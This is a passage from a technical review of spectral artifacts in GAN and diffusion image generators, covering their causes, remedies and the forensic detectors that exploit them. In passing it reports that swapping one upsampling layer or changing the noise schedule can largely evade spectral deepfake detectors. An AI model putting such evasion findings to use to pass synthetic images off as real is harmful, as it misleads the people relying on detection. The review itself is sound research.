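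| Bilinear | 62.1% | 86.0% |
| Binomial | 52.6% | 84.2% |

Smoother upsampling weakened the grid and made detection harder, so upsampling clearly contributes to the errors. But smoothing it didn't remove the evidence. The classifier for the binomial version still gave most weight to frequencies arranged in a grid, and a small convolutional network separated all three versions from real pictures with 100% accuracy.

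Dzanic and colleagues doubted that upsampling was the main cause. They fitted the curve b₁(f/0.75)^b₂ to the top quarter of each image's radial spectrum, where b₁ measures the amount of high-frequency content and b₂ how fast it changes with frequency. A classifier that used only these two numbers was 99.2% accurate on 1,024-pixel faces and 88.8% accurate on 256-pixel images. The generators differed widely in b₁, but their spectra all decayed more slowly than those of real photographs. Dzanic and colleagues accepted that upsampling changes the amount of high-frequency content, but saw no sign that it determines the decay. They also continued training ALAE with and without regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting noise, and the decay hardly changed.

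The explanation they preferred comes from Khayatkhoei and Elgammal (2020), in *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. A 5 × 5 filter has 25 weights. On a grid 128 pixels wide, those 25 numbers determine how the filter treats 16,384 frequencies, so it can't adjust one frequency without changing its neighbours. For a filter k pixels wide on a grid d pixels wide, with independent random starting weights, the correlation between diagonally adjacent frequencies is

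sin²(πk/d) / (k² sin²(π/d)).

With k = 5, this is 0.23 on an 8-pixel grid and 0.995 on a 128-pixel grid. Early layers have small grids, so they can shape the low frequencies quite freely. The highest frequencies exist only on the last and largest grids, where the filters are least flexible.

Khayatkhoei and Elgammal tested whether GANs have trouble with high frequencies only because photographs contain so little power there. They flipped the sign of every second pixel in a checkerboard pattern, which swaps an image's low and high frequencies without losing information. If low power were the only cause, GANs should have learned the flipped images as well as the originals. The GANs did much worse on the flipped images, even though the researchers flipped the generated images back before measuring their quality.

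| GAN | FID, ordinary faces | FID, flipped faces |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 21.0 | 328.7 |
| PG-GAN | 8.7 | 23.1 |
| StyleGAN2 | 6.1 | 343.6 |

GANs have a bias against high frequencies that doesn't depend on variance. It is less certain that inflexible filters cause this bias, because these networks also contain upsampling layers. PG-GAN, which performed best, uses nearest-neighbour upsampling, while StyleGAN2 uses bilinear upsampling, which removes much more of the highest frequencies. If upsampling caused the bias, the results would look much the same.

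### Changing only the last layer

A year later, Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, challenged the view that the errors were intrinsic to convolutional generators. They reasoned that a grid can't represent frequencies above its own limit, so errors at the highest frequencies must arise after the last doubling of resolution. They took three GANs that used transposed convolution and changed only that last upsampling step, keeping everything else, including the loss and the discriminator, the same. They tried zero insertion, nearest-neighbour and bilinear upsampling, and varied the size and number of filters.

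All 15 training runs with zero insertion, counting the three unmodified GANs, had the wrong decay at high frequencies. Of the 24 runs with interpolation, 22 matched the decay of the real photographs reasonably well, and FID stayed comparable. Chandrasegaran and colleagues got the same result with bedroom pictures and with a network that reconstructed 512-pixel faces. The exception was StarGAN, which edits existing face photographs. Bilinear upsampling corrected its spectrum but nearest-neighbour upsampling did not, and the researchers did not explain why.

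Chandrasegaran and colleagues also cast doubt on the spectral loss that Durall and colleagues had proposed as a remedy. The released code for the loss also replaced the last transposed convolution with nearest-neighbour upsampling and three 5 × 5 filters, and they found that this replacement was enough to correct the high-frequency errors without the loss.

They then trained the detector of Dzanic and colleagues on images from each unmodified GAN and tested it on images from the modified versions. On faces, it detected between 68% and nearly 100% of the images made with zero insertion, but fewer than 0.5% of those made with interpolation. A forger can therefore evade this detector almost completely by changing one layer to use interpolation.

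This doesn't show that the modified GANs are undetectable, because the detector had never seen their images. Schwarz and colleagues trained a similar detector on images from the same GAN it was tested on, a small one with interpolation, and it was 72% accurate on 64-pixel faces and 88% on 128-pixel cats. Frank and colleagues had reached 100% on three StyleGAN variants that upsampled by repeating or smoothing pixels. Averaging over directions, as Chandrasegaran and colleagues did, can also hide a grid pattern, because it mixes the grid's strong points with weaker ones. Still, their main conclusion holds: convolutional generators can reproduce the decay of real spectra, and the early GANs failed to largely because of one layer.

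### Why the filters leave the copies in place

A filter after the zero insertion could have removed the copies. Nearest-neighbour upsampling is zero insertion followed by a filter two pixels wide, so nearest-neighbour upsampling with a trained 5 × 5 filter is the same as zero insertion with a particular kind of 6 × 6 filter, which a 7 × 7 filter can represent exactly. Chandrasegaran and colleagues trained both designs, and in all three GANs the version with nearest-neighbour upsampling and a 5 × 5 filter matched real spectra, while the one with zero insertion and a 7 × 7 filter did not. The second version could have produced the same output as the first, but training did not lead it to do so.

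To find the cause, Schwarz and colleagues tested the generator and discriminator of a GAN separately. In the generator tests, zero insertion left a spurious peak at the highest frequency, as did reshaping, which builds a finer grid out of several parallel coarse ones. When the researchers added a loss on the logarithm of the spectrum, which weights proportional errors equally at weak and strong frequencies, the filters learned to remove the peak. The loss helped less with bilinear upsampling, whose images lacked high frequencies because the upsampling suppressed them and the filters had trouble restoring them.

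To test the discriminator, they removed the generator and adjusted the pixels of ten images directly, using only the discriminator's feedback. On their artificial images with equally strong low- and high-frequency peaks, both peaks appeared at about the same rate. The discriminator gave poor feedback at frequencies with little power, whether those frequencies were high or low. In photographs, the high frequencies have little power, so the discriminator's insensitivity to weak signals looks like insensitivity to high frequencies.

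Both sides of the dispute were partly right, because upsampling determines the error the generator starts with and weak training feedback leaves it there. This explanation fits the experiments with the last layer rather well. Zero insertion creates an error at frequencies where photographs have little power, and the discriminator hardly penalises it, so training does little to make the generator's filters remove it. With interpolation, the generator starts with little power at high frequencies, much as photographs do.

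But the account doesn't cover every GAN. StyleGAN2 uses bilinear upsampling and should have too little power at the highest frequencies, yet Schwarz and colleagues found a peak there. A spectral classifier detected its 1,024-pixel faces with 99% accuracy. Adding a second discriminator that received only the radial spectrum reduced the accuracy to 94% but didn't remove the peak. It worked better on pictures of dogs, where it cut the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 66%, but FID worsened from 7.4 to 12.1.

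The peak was prominent when they averaged power over all images and then took the logarithm, but not when they averaged the logarithms. This suggests that a minority of images with very strong peaks accounted for much of it.

### A rise at the very end

Li and colleagues returned to this leftover peak in 2026 and called it spectral tail uplift. If S(ρ) is the radial power spectrum, with frequency ρ running from 0 to 1, they measure the uplift as

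Δ = log₁₀ S(1) − min log₁₀ S(ρ), with the minimum taken over ρ ≥ ρ₀,

where ρ₀ marks the start of the tail.

They attribute the uplift to activations, the simple functions that a network applies to each value separately between its filters. A filter can only strengthen or weaken the frequencies it receives, but an activation can create new ones. For example, squaring a wave of frequency M produces a wave of frequency 2M, since cos²(Mt) = ½ + ½ cos(2Mt). Their first theorem generalises this to polynomial activations. If a signal's highest frequency is M, with coefficient x̂_M, and the activation is a polynomial of degree d with leading coefficient a_d, then the output's highest frequency is dM, with coefficient a_d(x̂_M)^d. This follows because raising a signal to the power d adds up d of its frequencies at a time, and the only way to reach dM is to use M every time. Their second theorem follows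 a single wave through L layers, where its frequency can grow from k₀ to d^L k₀ as long as no filter blocks it.

The idea that activations create new frequencies predates the work of Li and colleagues. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), which introduced StyleGAN3, identified the activation as the only operation in its design that does so. StyleGAN3 therefore doubles the resolution temporarily, applies the activation, and filters out the unwanted high frequencies before returning to the original resolution. Li and colleagues further propose that these frequencies accumulate at the end of the spectrum in nearly all modern generators, and they present experiments to support this.

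They passed photographs and pink noise (random noise with more power at low frequencies) through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and measured Δ in the output. The pink noise had no uplift before encoding.

| Version of the autoencoder | Δ, pink noise | Δ, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights, original activations | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Trained weights, no activations | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random weights, original activations | 0.04 | 0.06 |

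The second version replaced each activation with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Replacing the activations with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, made the uplift stronger. Eight other autoencoders and image tokenisers gave consistent results. The effect is fairly small. A Δ of 0.12 to 0.14 means power at the highest frequency is 32% to 38% above the minimum of the tail. Training roughly doubles or triples what the untrained network produces.

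Li and colleagues answer Chandrasegaran and colleagues by separating two effects. They argue that replacing zero insertion corrects the decay over the upper part of the spectrum, but that the upturn at the extreme end also appears in generators that never used zero insertion in their last step. The two findings are compatible, because Chandrasegaran and colleagues compared the spectra by eye and could easily have missed a rise of about a third at the last few frequencies. The peak in StyleGAN2 also supports the reply, since that network interpolates.

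### How well do harmonics explain it?

The experiments are good evidence that both activations and training matter, but weaker evidence for the specific mechanism. Li and colleagues say their mathematics describes one mechanism and is not a full model of a generator. It leaves out attention, normalisation, residual connections and upsampling.

Their theorems show that a new frequency can appear, but not that it will be strong enough to see. For five layers with d = 2, an input wave of amplitude 1, a leading coefficient of 1 and filters that leave the amplitude unchanged, the formula gives the top harmonic a power of (½)⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. Doubling the strength of the first filter multiplies this by 2⁶⁴ and brings the power back to 1. Since one filter can change the prediction by 19 orders of magnitude, we can learn little from it about real networks, whose visible uplift may well come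 from lower harmonics.

Another difficulty is that the theorems describe a continuous signal, in which frequencies can rise without limit, whereas a row of 256 pixels can hold at most 128 cycles. As *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) explains, frequencies above the limit fold back into the range below it, which is called aliasing. Squaring a wave of 60 cycles gives one of 120, close to the limit. But squaring a wave of 100 cycles should give one of 200, which appears on the grid as a wave of 56 cycles, near the middle of the range. So new harmonics don't necessarily collect at the highest frequencies, and something else, presumably the trained filters, has to concentrate them there.

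The assumption of polynomial activations is less limiting than it seems. Real networks mostly use functions such as ReLU or its smoother relative SiLU. Li and colleagues note that a polynomial can approximate a smooth activation over a limited range. ReLU has a sharp corner, which can create arbitrarily high frequencies, so it should cause at least as much high-frequency error as a polynomial. The stronger uplift with ReLU is consistent with this.

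The omission of upsampling is a bigger problem, because upsampling also moves power to the top of the spectrum. Upsampling alone isn't sufficient, since the autoencoder showed no uplift when its activations were removed and its upsampling layers were kept. But activations and upsampling could work together. ReLU makes every value zero or positive, which gives the internal grids a large average value and changes their low frequencies. A later upsampling step can then copy those low frequencies towards the top of the spectrum. In that case, removing the activations would remove the uplift even if harmonics had little to do with it. Removing them would also give the trained filters inputs quite unlike those they learned from. A more direct test would be to measure Δ in a generator such as StyleGAN3, which filters out the new frequencies after each activation.

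### A detector trained on the tail

Li and colleagues used the uplift to build a detector called STAL, for Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning. Its main network is a large pretrained vision model that takes pixels as input. During training, a second network processes the spectrum, with one branch for the range from ρ = 0.7 to 1, and the main network learns to produce features that agree with it. They discard the second network after training, so the detector does not need to compute a spectrum. They trained the detector on ordinary photographs and reconstructions of the same photographs, which makes it less likely to rely on differences in subject matter.

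On nine benchmarks, STAL had an average balanced accuracy of 97.0%, compared with 94.2% for the same vision network without help from the spectrum. Most of its accuracy therefore comes from the vision network. Using the spectral network directly at test time gave 96.0%. Restricting the tail branch to the top tenth of the spectrum, from 0.9 to 1, still improved accuracy by 2.1 percentage points over the plain vision network, while a band three times as wide that stopped at 0.9 improved it by only 0.3. This is good evidence that the highest frequencies carry information about whether an image is generated, whatever puts it there.

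## What goes wrong at high frequencies in diffusion models, and can it be corrected?

As diffusion models began to replace GANs, researchers checked whether the new models' images contained the same errors. Ricker and colleagues (preprint 2022, conference paper 2024) took generated images of bedrooms, subtracted a smoothed copy of each to bring out the fine detail, and averaged the two-dimensional spectra. All five GANs showed strong artifacts, mostly a regular grid. Four of the five diffusion models had almost none, although their networks also contain upsampling layers. The exception was the latent diffusion model, whose developers had trained its decoder against a discriminator, as in a GAN.

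At a threshold that flags 1% of real pictures, a detector trained on all five GANs caught 26% of the diffusion pictures, while one trained on all five diffusion models caught 94% of the GAN pictures. Ricker and colleagues think this is because a detector trained on GAN pictures can rely on marks peculiar to GANs, whereas one trained on diffusion pictures, which lack such obvious marks, has to learn signs that both families share. The diffusion pictures did, however, have too little power at the highest frequencies.

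### The last few denoising steps

To find out when this deficit arises, Ricker and colleagues stopped ADM, a diffusion model from OpenAI, at different points during generation. ADM takes 1,000 steps, counting down from t = 1,000 (pure noise) to t = 0. They compared the spectrum of 512 unfinished images with that of 50,000 real ones. The spectra matched best at about t = 10, when the unfinished images were still visibly noisy. Over the last few steps, the high frequencies fell below their level in real images. Presumably the leftover noise had been making up for fine detail that the model hadn't generated, and removing the noise exposed the shortfall.

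They suspected the weighting of the training objective, which determines how much the error at each noise level counts, of causing the errors. The variational bound, which measures how probable the model makes the training data, gives a large weight to the levels near t = 0. It is hard to train with, so developers of early diffusion models mostly used a simpler loss that weights all levels equally and produces better-looking pictures. Compared with the bound, the simpler loss gives less weight to the levels at which fine detail forms, and ADM's prediction error was highest at those levels. ADM's loss includes the bound with a weight of 0.001, and ADM reproduced high frequencies better than the original diffusion model, DDPM, though still not accurately.

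Ricker and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and did not retrain a model with a different weighting. The weighting can't be the whole cause, because the same trained network had a smaller deficit with more sampling steps. DDIM, a deterministic way of running the same network, reproduced the spectrum more accurately with fewer steps.

### The signal-to-noise ratio of each frequency

Falck and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, looked for the cause in the noise itself. DDPM turns a training image x₀ into a noisy version

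x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε,

where ε is white Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. The Fourier transform is linear, so the same equation holds for every Fourier coefficient. White noise has the same variance, 1 − ᾱ_t, in all of them. The image's variance in coefficient i, written C_i, falls steeply with frequency. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of coefficient i is therefore

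SNR_t(i) = ᾱ_t C_i / (1 − ᾱ_t).

In a 256-pixel picture with a 1/f² spectrum, the bottom octave has 4,096 times the variance of the top octave, so its SNR is also 4,096 times higher (36 dB) at every step.

In DDPM's original schedule, for example, the variance of the noise added in each step rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. Suppose a coefficient in the lowest octave has a variance of 64, on a scale where the final noise has a variance of 1. The table gives the step at which the SNR falls to each value.

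| Octave (cycles per image) | Variance C | SNR = 10 | SNR = 1 | SNR = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 64 | 443 | 641 | 799 |
| 8–16 | 1 | 93 | 259 | 485 |
| 64–128 | 1/64 | 9 | 35 | 116 |

The finest detail is almost gone by step 116, when the coarse shapes are still nearly intact. Its SNR falls from 10 to 0.1 in about 107 steps, compared with 356 for the coarsest waves. Generation runs the same steps backwards, so the model has to produce the finest detail in roughly the last hundred. A sampler that takes only 50 evenly spaced steps has about five in which to produce it.

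The forward process destroys high frequencies early because of the power law and quickly because of the noise schedule. Each step multiplies the SNR of every frequency by the same factor, because C_i cancels in the ratio of consecutive SNRs. DDPM's first steps, which destroy the fine detail, reduce the SNR sharply, and the second step alone more than halves it.

### Why the reverse step stops being Gaussian

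When DDPM generates an image, it draws each slightly cleaner version from a Gaussian distribution whose mean the network predicts. The true distribution follows from Bayes' rule. If y_t is a Fourier coefficient at step t, then

q(y_{t−1} | y_t) = q(y_t | y_{t−1}) q(y_{t−1}) / q(y_t).

The first factor on the right is Gaussian because the added noise is Gaussian. If the step adds little noise, this factor is a narrow peak, and q(y_{t−1}) varies so little across it that the product is nearly Gaussian too. If the step adds a lot of noise compared with the spread of the coefficient, the peak is wide, and any irregularity in q(y_{t−1}) carries over to the product.

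Falck and colleagues use an extreme example to prove that this can happen. Suppose a coefficient is always very close to −1 or +1, and one step adds noise with a variance of 4. If the noisy value is 0, the original was equally likely to be near −1 or near +1. Even if the noisy value is 1, the odds are only about 62 to 38 in favour of +1. The true distribution of the original value therefore has two narrow peaks, and a Gaussian wide enough to cover both would mostly produce values the coefficient never takes.

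In real photographs the effect is much milder. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs, Falck and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the true reverse distribution from a Gaussian at the first noise level. It was 1.8 × 10⁻² for a high-frequency coefficient and 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ for a low-frequency one, a ratio of about 58. Both values are small, so the argument depends on such errors accumulating over many steps, which Falck and colleagues consider likely but did not measure. It also depends on the fine detail of photographs being non-Gaussian, because with Gaussian data the reverse step would be exactly Gaussian however much noise it removed.

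### Adding noise to all frequencies at the same rate

Their remedy, called EqualSNR, gives the noise the same power spectrum as the images. The noise variance in coefficient i is proportional to C_i, so C_i cancels from the SNR, which then falls at the same rate at all frequencies. In training, they measure C_i over the whole data set, add the coloured noise to each image's Fourier coefficients, and transform the result back into pixels. An ordinary U-Net then predicts the clean image. The loss divides the squared error in each coefficient by C_i, so a 10% error in a weak frequency adds as much to the loss as a 10% error in a strong one. With this noise, the KL divergence was 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ at the high frequency and 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ at the low one.

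Falck and colleagues compared generated images with real ones using a logistic classifier. Its inputs were the two numbers that Dzanic and colleagues' detector takes from the high-frequency end of each image's spectrum. The classifier separated DDPM images from real ones with 62% to 65% accuracy, depending on whether it used the top 5%, 15% or 25% of frequencies. For EqualSNR images, accuracy was about 52% in each band, barely better than guessing. The two models performed similarly at low frequencies.

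They also split the data into 100 parts and tested whether the classifier beat chance in each. At the 5% significance level, it did so in 99 or 100 parts for DDPM and in 10 to 16 for EqualSNR. We would expect about 5 if the EqualSNR spectra were perfect, so a faint difference may remain.

A second experiment used artificial images that contain only fine detail, with 46 to 50 white pixels scattered over a black background. DDPM generated too many white pixels on average, while EqualSNR generated the right number.

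Ordinary image quality didn't suffer much. To control for the overall amount of noise, Falck and colleagues ran each method once with its own schedule and once with a schedule calibrated to match the other method's average SNR at every step. The table gives FID after 1,000 sampling steps (lower is better).

| Method and schedule | CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | Faces, 64 pixels | Churches, 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
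| DDPM, own schedule | 17.7 | 8.62 | 23.22 |
| EqualSNR, calibrated to DDPM | 15.73 | 8.56 | 19.80 |
| EqualSNR, own schedule | 13.63 | 10.37 | 24.05 |
| DDPM, calibrated to EqualSNR | 13.85 | 6.59 | 20.09 |

When each method's best run is compared, EqualSNR performs about as well as DDPM on two data sets and worse on faces. It does better than DDPM when there are few steps. With 50 steps on the church pictures, its best FID was 19.42, compared with 29.36 for DDPM.

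The high-frequency error in these models came largely from a design choice, and changing that choice removed most of the error without a larger network or more data. Falck and colleagues warn in their impact statement that the same change could make deepfakes harder to detect.

It is uncertain how far this result extends. The networks were standard U-Nets, and the largest images were 128 pixels wide. The classifier was deliberately simple and scored only 65% even on DDPM images, so a stronger detector might still recognise EqualSNR images easily. The test also suits EqualSNR, because its starting noise already has the average power spectrum of real photographs. The network only has to preserve that spectrum, and the classifier uses no other information.

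It is also unclear which part of EqualSNR is responsible for its results, since it changes both the noise and the loss. Dividing by C_i gives weak frequencies far more weight in the loss, which is similar in spirit to a remedy based on Ricker and colleagues' hypothesis. With this weighting, a linear denoiser would also learn all frequencies equally fast, instead of in times proportional to 1/λ. The Gaussian argument applies to a sampler that draws a random value at every step, but Falck and colleagues generated their images with a version of DDIM, which doesn't. They state that DDIM has a similar problem but don't derive it. Training a model on white noise with the reweighted loss would help separate these explanations.

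### Should fine detail come at the same time, or later?

Several other groups agree that white noise is a poor default for images, but they disagree on what should replace it. Mao and Li (2026), in *Flicker-DDPM*, also matched the noise to the spectrum of CIFAR-10 and divided out its colour in the loss. Their model reached an FID of 12.2 with 150 steps, while the white-noise version needed 500 steps to reach 13.0. The gap in FID between the two models shrank to about one point when both used 500 steps, so the benefit was mostly speed. Jiralerspong, Earnshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Inductive Bias in Diffusion Models through Frequency-Based Noise Control*, found that the best noise spectrum depends on the data set.

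In *WaiT for the Signal*, Lehman Pavasovic, Vallaeys and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach to EqualSNR by delaying the high frequencies further. They used JiT, the pixel-generating transformer whose high-frequency deficit Degeorge and colleagues measured. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues found that before about t = 0.25 (where t = 0 is pure noise), the noisy fine detail contains almost no information about the clean detail (less than 0.01 nats), so any processing the network does on it is wasted.

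Their method, WaiT, uses a wavelet transform to split each image into a half-size average and a set of fine differences. The average follows the normal schedule. The differences remain pure noise until t* = 0.25 and then follow their own clock,

t_fine = max(0, (t − t*) / (1 − t*)),

which reaches 1 at the same moment as the main one. Until t*, the network works only on the half-size image, which has a quarter of the tokens. WaiT reached an FID of 1.43 on 512-pixel images and cut sampling computation by up to half compared with JiT.

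FID is a weak test of fine detail because it first shrinks every image to 299 by 299 pixels. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues therefore added a measure that compares only the high-frequency wavelet coefficients of real and generated images. WaiT beat the best pixel-space and latent-space models on that measure too.

The theory behind EqualSNR doesn't easily explain this result. If fine detail suffers because the model must generate it in too few steps, then restricting it to the last three quarters of the schedule should make it worse. Perhaps the loss matters more than the timing. WaiT weights the error in each band by that band's noise level, which a single loss on pixels can't do. The order does seem to matter in one respect, since generating high frequencies first failed in numerous experiments by Falck and colleagues.

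A less radical option is to keep white noise and choose its strength more carefully. In *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules*, Esteves and Makadia (2026) fitted a power law to each training image's spectrum and used the fit to set that image's noise schedule. They found that a common fixed schedule wipes out some low-contrast images by the halfway point and barely changes some detailed ones in its first tenth. Before generating an image, their method predicts a suitable spectrum from the prompt or class. On 512-pixel images, their smaller model had an FID of 1.79 with 256 steps, compared with 2.19 for the same architecture with an ordinary schedule and 512 steps.

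### Changing the loss or the sampler

Other researchers changed the loss instead of the noise. *Frequency-Aware Flow Matching for High-Quality Image Generation* (2026) processes low and high frequencies in a separate branch of the network, and adding losses on that branch lowered FID from 4.67 to 2.95. *DeCo* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2025) weights frequencies in the loss using the tables that set how coarsely JPEG compression rounds each one. The rounding is coarser for detail that viewers are less likely to notice, which is mostly at high frequencies. The weighted loss lowered FID from 34.12 to 31.35.

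DeCo's loss gives less weight to frequencies that people can't see well, but a detector can still measure them. A developer who adopts it could get more attractive images while the error at the highest frequencies stays the same or grows. Most of these papers report FID and similar quality scores instead of power spectra, so their improvements are poor evidence that the high-frequency error has gone.

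In *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling*, Davidson, Issachar and Benaim (2026) measured spectra and found that the error persists in recent models and depends on the sampler. Deterministic sampling gave too much power at low frequencies and too little at high ones. Stochastic sampling, which adds fresh white noise at every step, gave too little power at all frequencies. They also found that noise added in one frequency band tends to become image detail in the same band. Their sampler therefore keeps the total amount of added noise fixed but directs it to the bands that are still unfinished, which are the high ones late in the process.

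This brought the spectrum closer to the real one and lowered FID from 8.26 to 6.27 on SiT, a latent diffusion transformer, and from 11.88 to 8.31 on the largest JiT model tested. It matters most for detection that the method requires no retraining, because anyone who can run an open model can change its sampler, whereas EqualSNR requires training a model from scratch.

### What large models use

None of the large models with published schedules adds noise to all frequencies at the same rate. The closest is NVIDIA's *Edify Image* (2024), a text-to-image family whose base model has 2.7 billion parameters. It splits images into three frequency bands and fades each at its own rate. But like WaiT, it fades the high frequencies faster than white noise alone would, so that the early part of generation can run at low resolution.

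SDXL, a widely used open model from Stability AI, was trained partly with noise that departs from white noise at the low-frequency end of the spectrum. Its last training stage used "offset noise" at a level of 0.05 (Podell, English et al., 2023, *SDXL*). Offset noise adds the same random number to every value in a channel of the image, so it changes only the zero frequency, which is the overall brightness or colour.

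A more common adjustment is to add more noise overall as images get larger, because coarse shapes extend over more pixels and are harder to hide. *Efficient and Faithful High-Resolution Image Editing with Sparse Cross-Resolution Denoising* (2026) gives settings for FLUX.2, a large text-to-image model from Black Forest Labs. If u is the position in the schedule, from 0 (clean) to 1 (noise), the share of noise in the mixture is

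s = e^μ u / (1 + (e^μ − 1) u),

with μ = 1.15 for images about 1,000 pixels wide and 2.30 for images about 4,000 pixels wide. Halfway through the schedule the mixture is thus 76% noise at the smaller size and 91% at the larger. A similar shift in *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) raised a score for following prompts from 23.6 to 49.6, so developers have a strong reason to use one.

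The shift applies to all frequencies but affects them unequally. It moves training and sampling towards high noise levels, where the model determines the composition, and leaves fewer steps for low noise levels, where it determines the detail. SDXL and FLUX.2 run diffusion on a compressed grid, so their schedules affect only the detail that the grid can hold. The decoder has to produce the finest pixel texture.

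## Which parts of an image give a generator away?

A power spectrum is computed over the whole image, so it measures how much fine detail there is but not where it is. A generated image could have the same spectrum as a real photograph but too much grain in the sky and too little in the trees. Some detectors therefore compare individual regions, and their designers often start from the physics of cameras.

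### What a camera adds

Photons reach a sensor at random, so the count at a pixel that collects N photons on average has a standard deviation of √N. This noise is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. The electronics add more noise, and the noise is different in every exposure.

Another part of the noise stays the same from one photograph to the next, because some pixels are slightly more sensitive to light than others. Forensic scientists call this fixed pattern photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU) and use it to match photographs to cameras. They subtract a denoised copy from each photograph X, which leaves a residual W. If K is the pattern of sensitivity errors, W is roughly KX plus random noise, and the least-squares estimate of K from many photographs is

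K̂ = Σ WᵢXᵢ / Σ Xᵢ²,

calculated separately at every pixel. The scenes and the random noise average out, and the pattern remains.

Cameras also create correlations between neighbouring pixels. Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, through a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, and the camera interpolates the other two. Suppose it fills in a missing green value with the average of four measured neighbours, each with independent noise of variance σ². The noise in the new value has a variance of σ²/4 and a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in each neighbour. The camera's software then reduces noise, sharpens edges and compresses the file, all of which change the correlations further.

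A generator has no sensor, so it will produce sensor traces only if training rewards it for imitating them. A sensor's fixed pattern differs from camera to camera, so it averages out to almost nothing over a large training set. Resizing the training photographs mixes neighbouring pixels and disrupts the traces of colour interpolation. A generator could in principle learn the random noise, but this is low-variance detail, which many networks learn last.

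However, a generator can learn a trace that is in the same place in every training picture. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, found an example in a standard collection of bedroom photographs, all JPEG-compressed at quality 75. JPEG works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and leaves a faint grid. Two diffusion models trained on the bedrooms reproduced this grid, but models of the same two types trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection in which the grid is barely visible, did not.

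### Fixed patterns from generators

Corvi and colleagues examined 15 generators. They took 1,000 images from each source, subtracted a denoised copy of each image, and averaged the power spectra and autocorrelations of what was left. The autocorrelation measures how strongly pixels a given distance apart vary together. It contains the same information as the power spectrum, but some patterns are easier to see in one than the other.

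None of the generators was free of artifacts. In latent diffusion models, the spacing of the pattern matched the factor by which the decoder enlarged its grid. With fourfold enlargement, the spectrum had peaks at multiples of 1/4 cycle per pixel and the autocorrelation repeated every four pixels. With eightfold enlargement, the peaks were at multiples of 1/8. The upsampling account of GAN artifacts would predict this. Since JPEG can also produce a pattern that repeats every eight pixels, such a pattern is poor evidence on its own that an image is synthetic.

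They also compared each generator's radial spectrum with that of its own training photographs, so that differences in subject wouldn't affect the result. Between 0.2 and 0.5 cycles per pixel, the photographs' spectra followed a power law almost exactly. Most generated images departed from it, usually with too little power at intermediate frequencies, and the generators reproduced detail along the diagonals especially poorly. Some generators did match one set of face photographs quite well, but interpolation had already removed some of the fine detail from those photographs.

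Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosts Beneath Textures*, applied the PRNU method to generators. They assembled 182,000 images from 13 generators, five of which start from an existing image, and as many real images. Averaging 5,000 images from one generator revealed a pattern specific to it, and single images usually matched the pattern of their own generator best. Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong, which have related architectures, also matched one another.

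A new generator will have a new pattern, so Wang and colleagues built a detector, DTS-Det, that looks for relations between local and global texture instead of any particular pattern. It removes the coarse content of an image with a wavelet transform and encodes the rest. This encoding directs a pretrained vision model's attention towards some patches and away from others, while a second pretrained model adds evidence from what the picture shows.

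| Test images | Two vision models, no texture guidance | DTS-Det |
|---|---|---|
| Same 13 generators as in training | 89.1% | 99.6% |
| PicoBanana (edited photographs) | 50.9% | 93.2% |
| RAID (images from other generators) | 63.2% | 94.1% |

The texture guidance clearly matters a lot on unfamiliar data. But I doubt that it works by finding missing sensor noise.

DTS-Det multiplies each wavelet coefficient by v/(v + σ²), where v is the coefficient's local variance and σ² is the assumed noise level. This is the usual formula for removing noise. An analyst studying camera noise would keep the remainder, σ²/(v + σ²). Where v is nine times σ², DTS-Det keeps 90% of the coefficient and the analyst would keep 10%. DTS-Det therefore seems to rely more on structured texture than on noise.

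### PatchCraft: comparing rich and poor texture

The idea of comparing regions within one image owes much to a detector from 2023. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCraft*, process an image as follows:

1. Cut 192 patches of 32 × 32 pixels from random places.
2. Score the texture of each patch by adding up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels in four directions.
3. Arrange the 64 highest-scoring patches into one 256 × 256 image and the 64 lowest-scoring patches into another, in order of score.
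4. Apply 30 high-pass filters to both images, followed by a small trained layer.
5. Subtract one result from the other and pass the difference to a convolutional classifier.

The shuffling destroys the subject of the picture, so the classifier has to use relations between nearby pixels. Zhong and colleagues trained it on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from a single GAN, ProGAN. Its average accuracy over 17 generators, including ProGAN, was 89.85%. It reached 98.4% on SDXL and 90.1% on Midjourney, but only 70.2% on CycleGAN, which restyles real photographs. Light JPEG compression, at quality 95, cut the average to about 72%.

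They expect the correlations between neighbouring pixels in a real photograph to be much the same in rich and poor texture, because the same sensor and software produce every region. In a generated image, they expect the correlations to differ, because rich texture has higher entropy and is harder to reproduce.

The first half can't be literally true. High-pass filtering a patch of clear sky leaves mostly noise, but filtering a patch of grass leaves mostly the detail of the grass, which has its own correlations. Sensor noise also varies with brightness, and noise-reduction software often smooths flat areas more than detailed ones. The second half equates texture with entropy, but the texture score is high for any strong local variation, including a printed checkerboard, which is entirely predictable.

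The detector can work without the premise, since the classifier can learn what difference is normal in photographs even if it isn't zero. Zhong and colleagues tested how much each step contributes. Accuracy fell by only 2.74 percentage points when they used randomly chosen patches instead of the richest and poorest. It fell by about 11 points without the high-pass filters, and by 17.13 when they used the intact image instead of shuffled patches. Keeping the filters from crossing the artificial edges between patches lowered accuracy by 3.26 points, so even those edges mattered slightly more than the contrast between rich and poor patches. Most of PatchCraft's success thus comes from hiding the subject and amplifying fine detail, wherever in the image that detail is.

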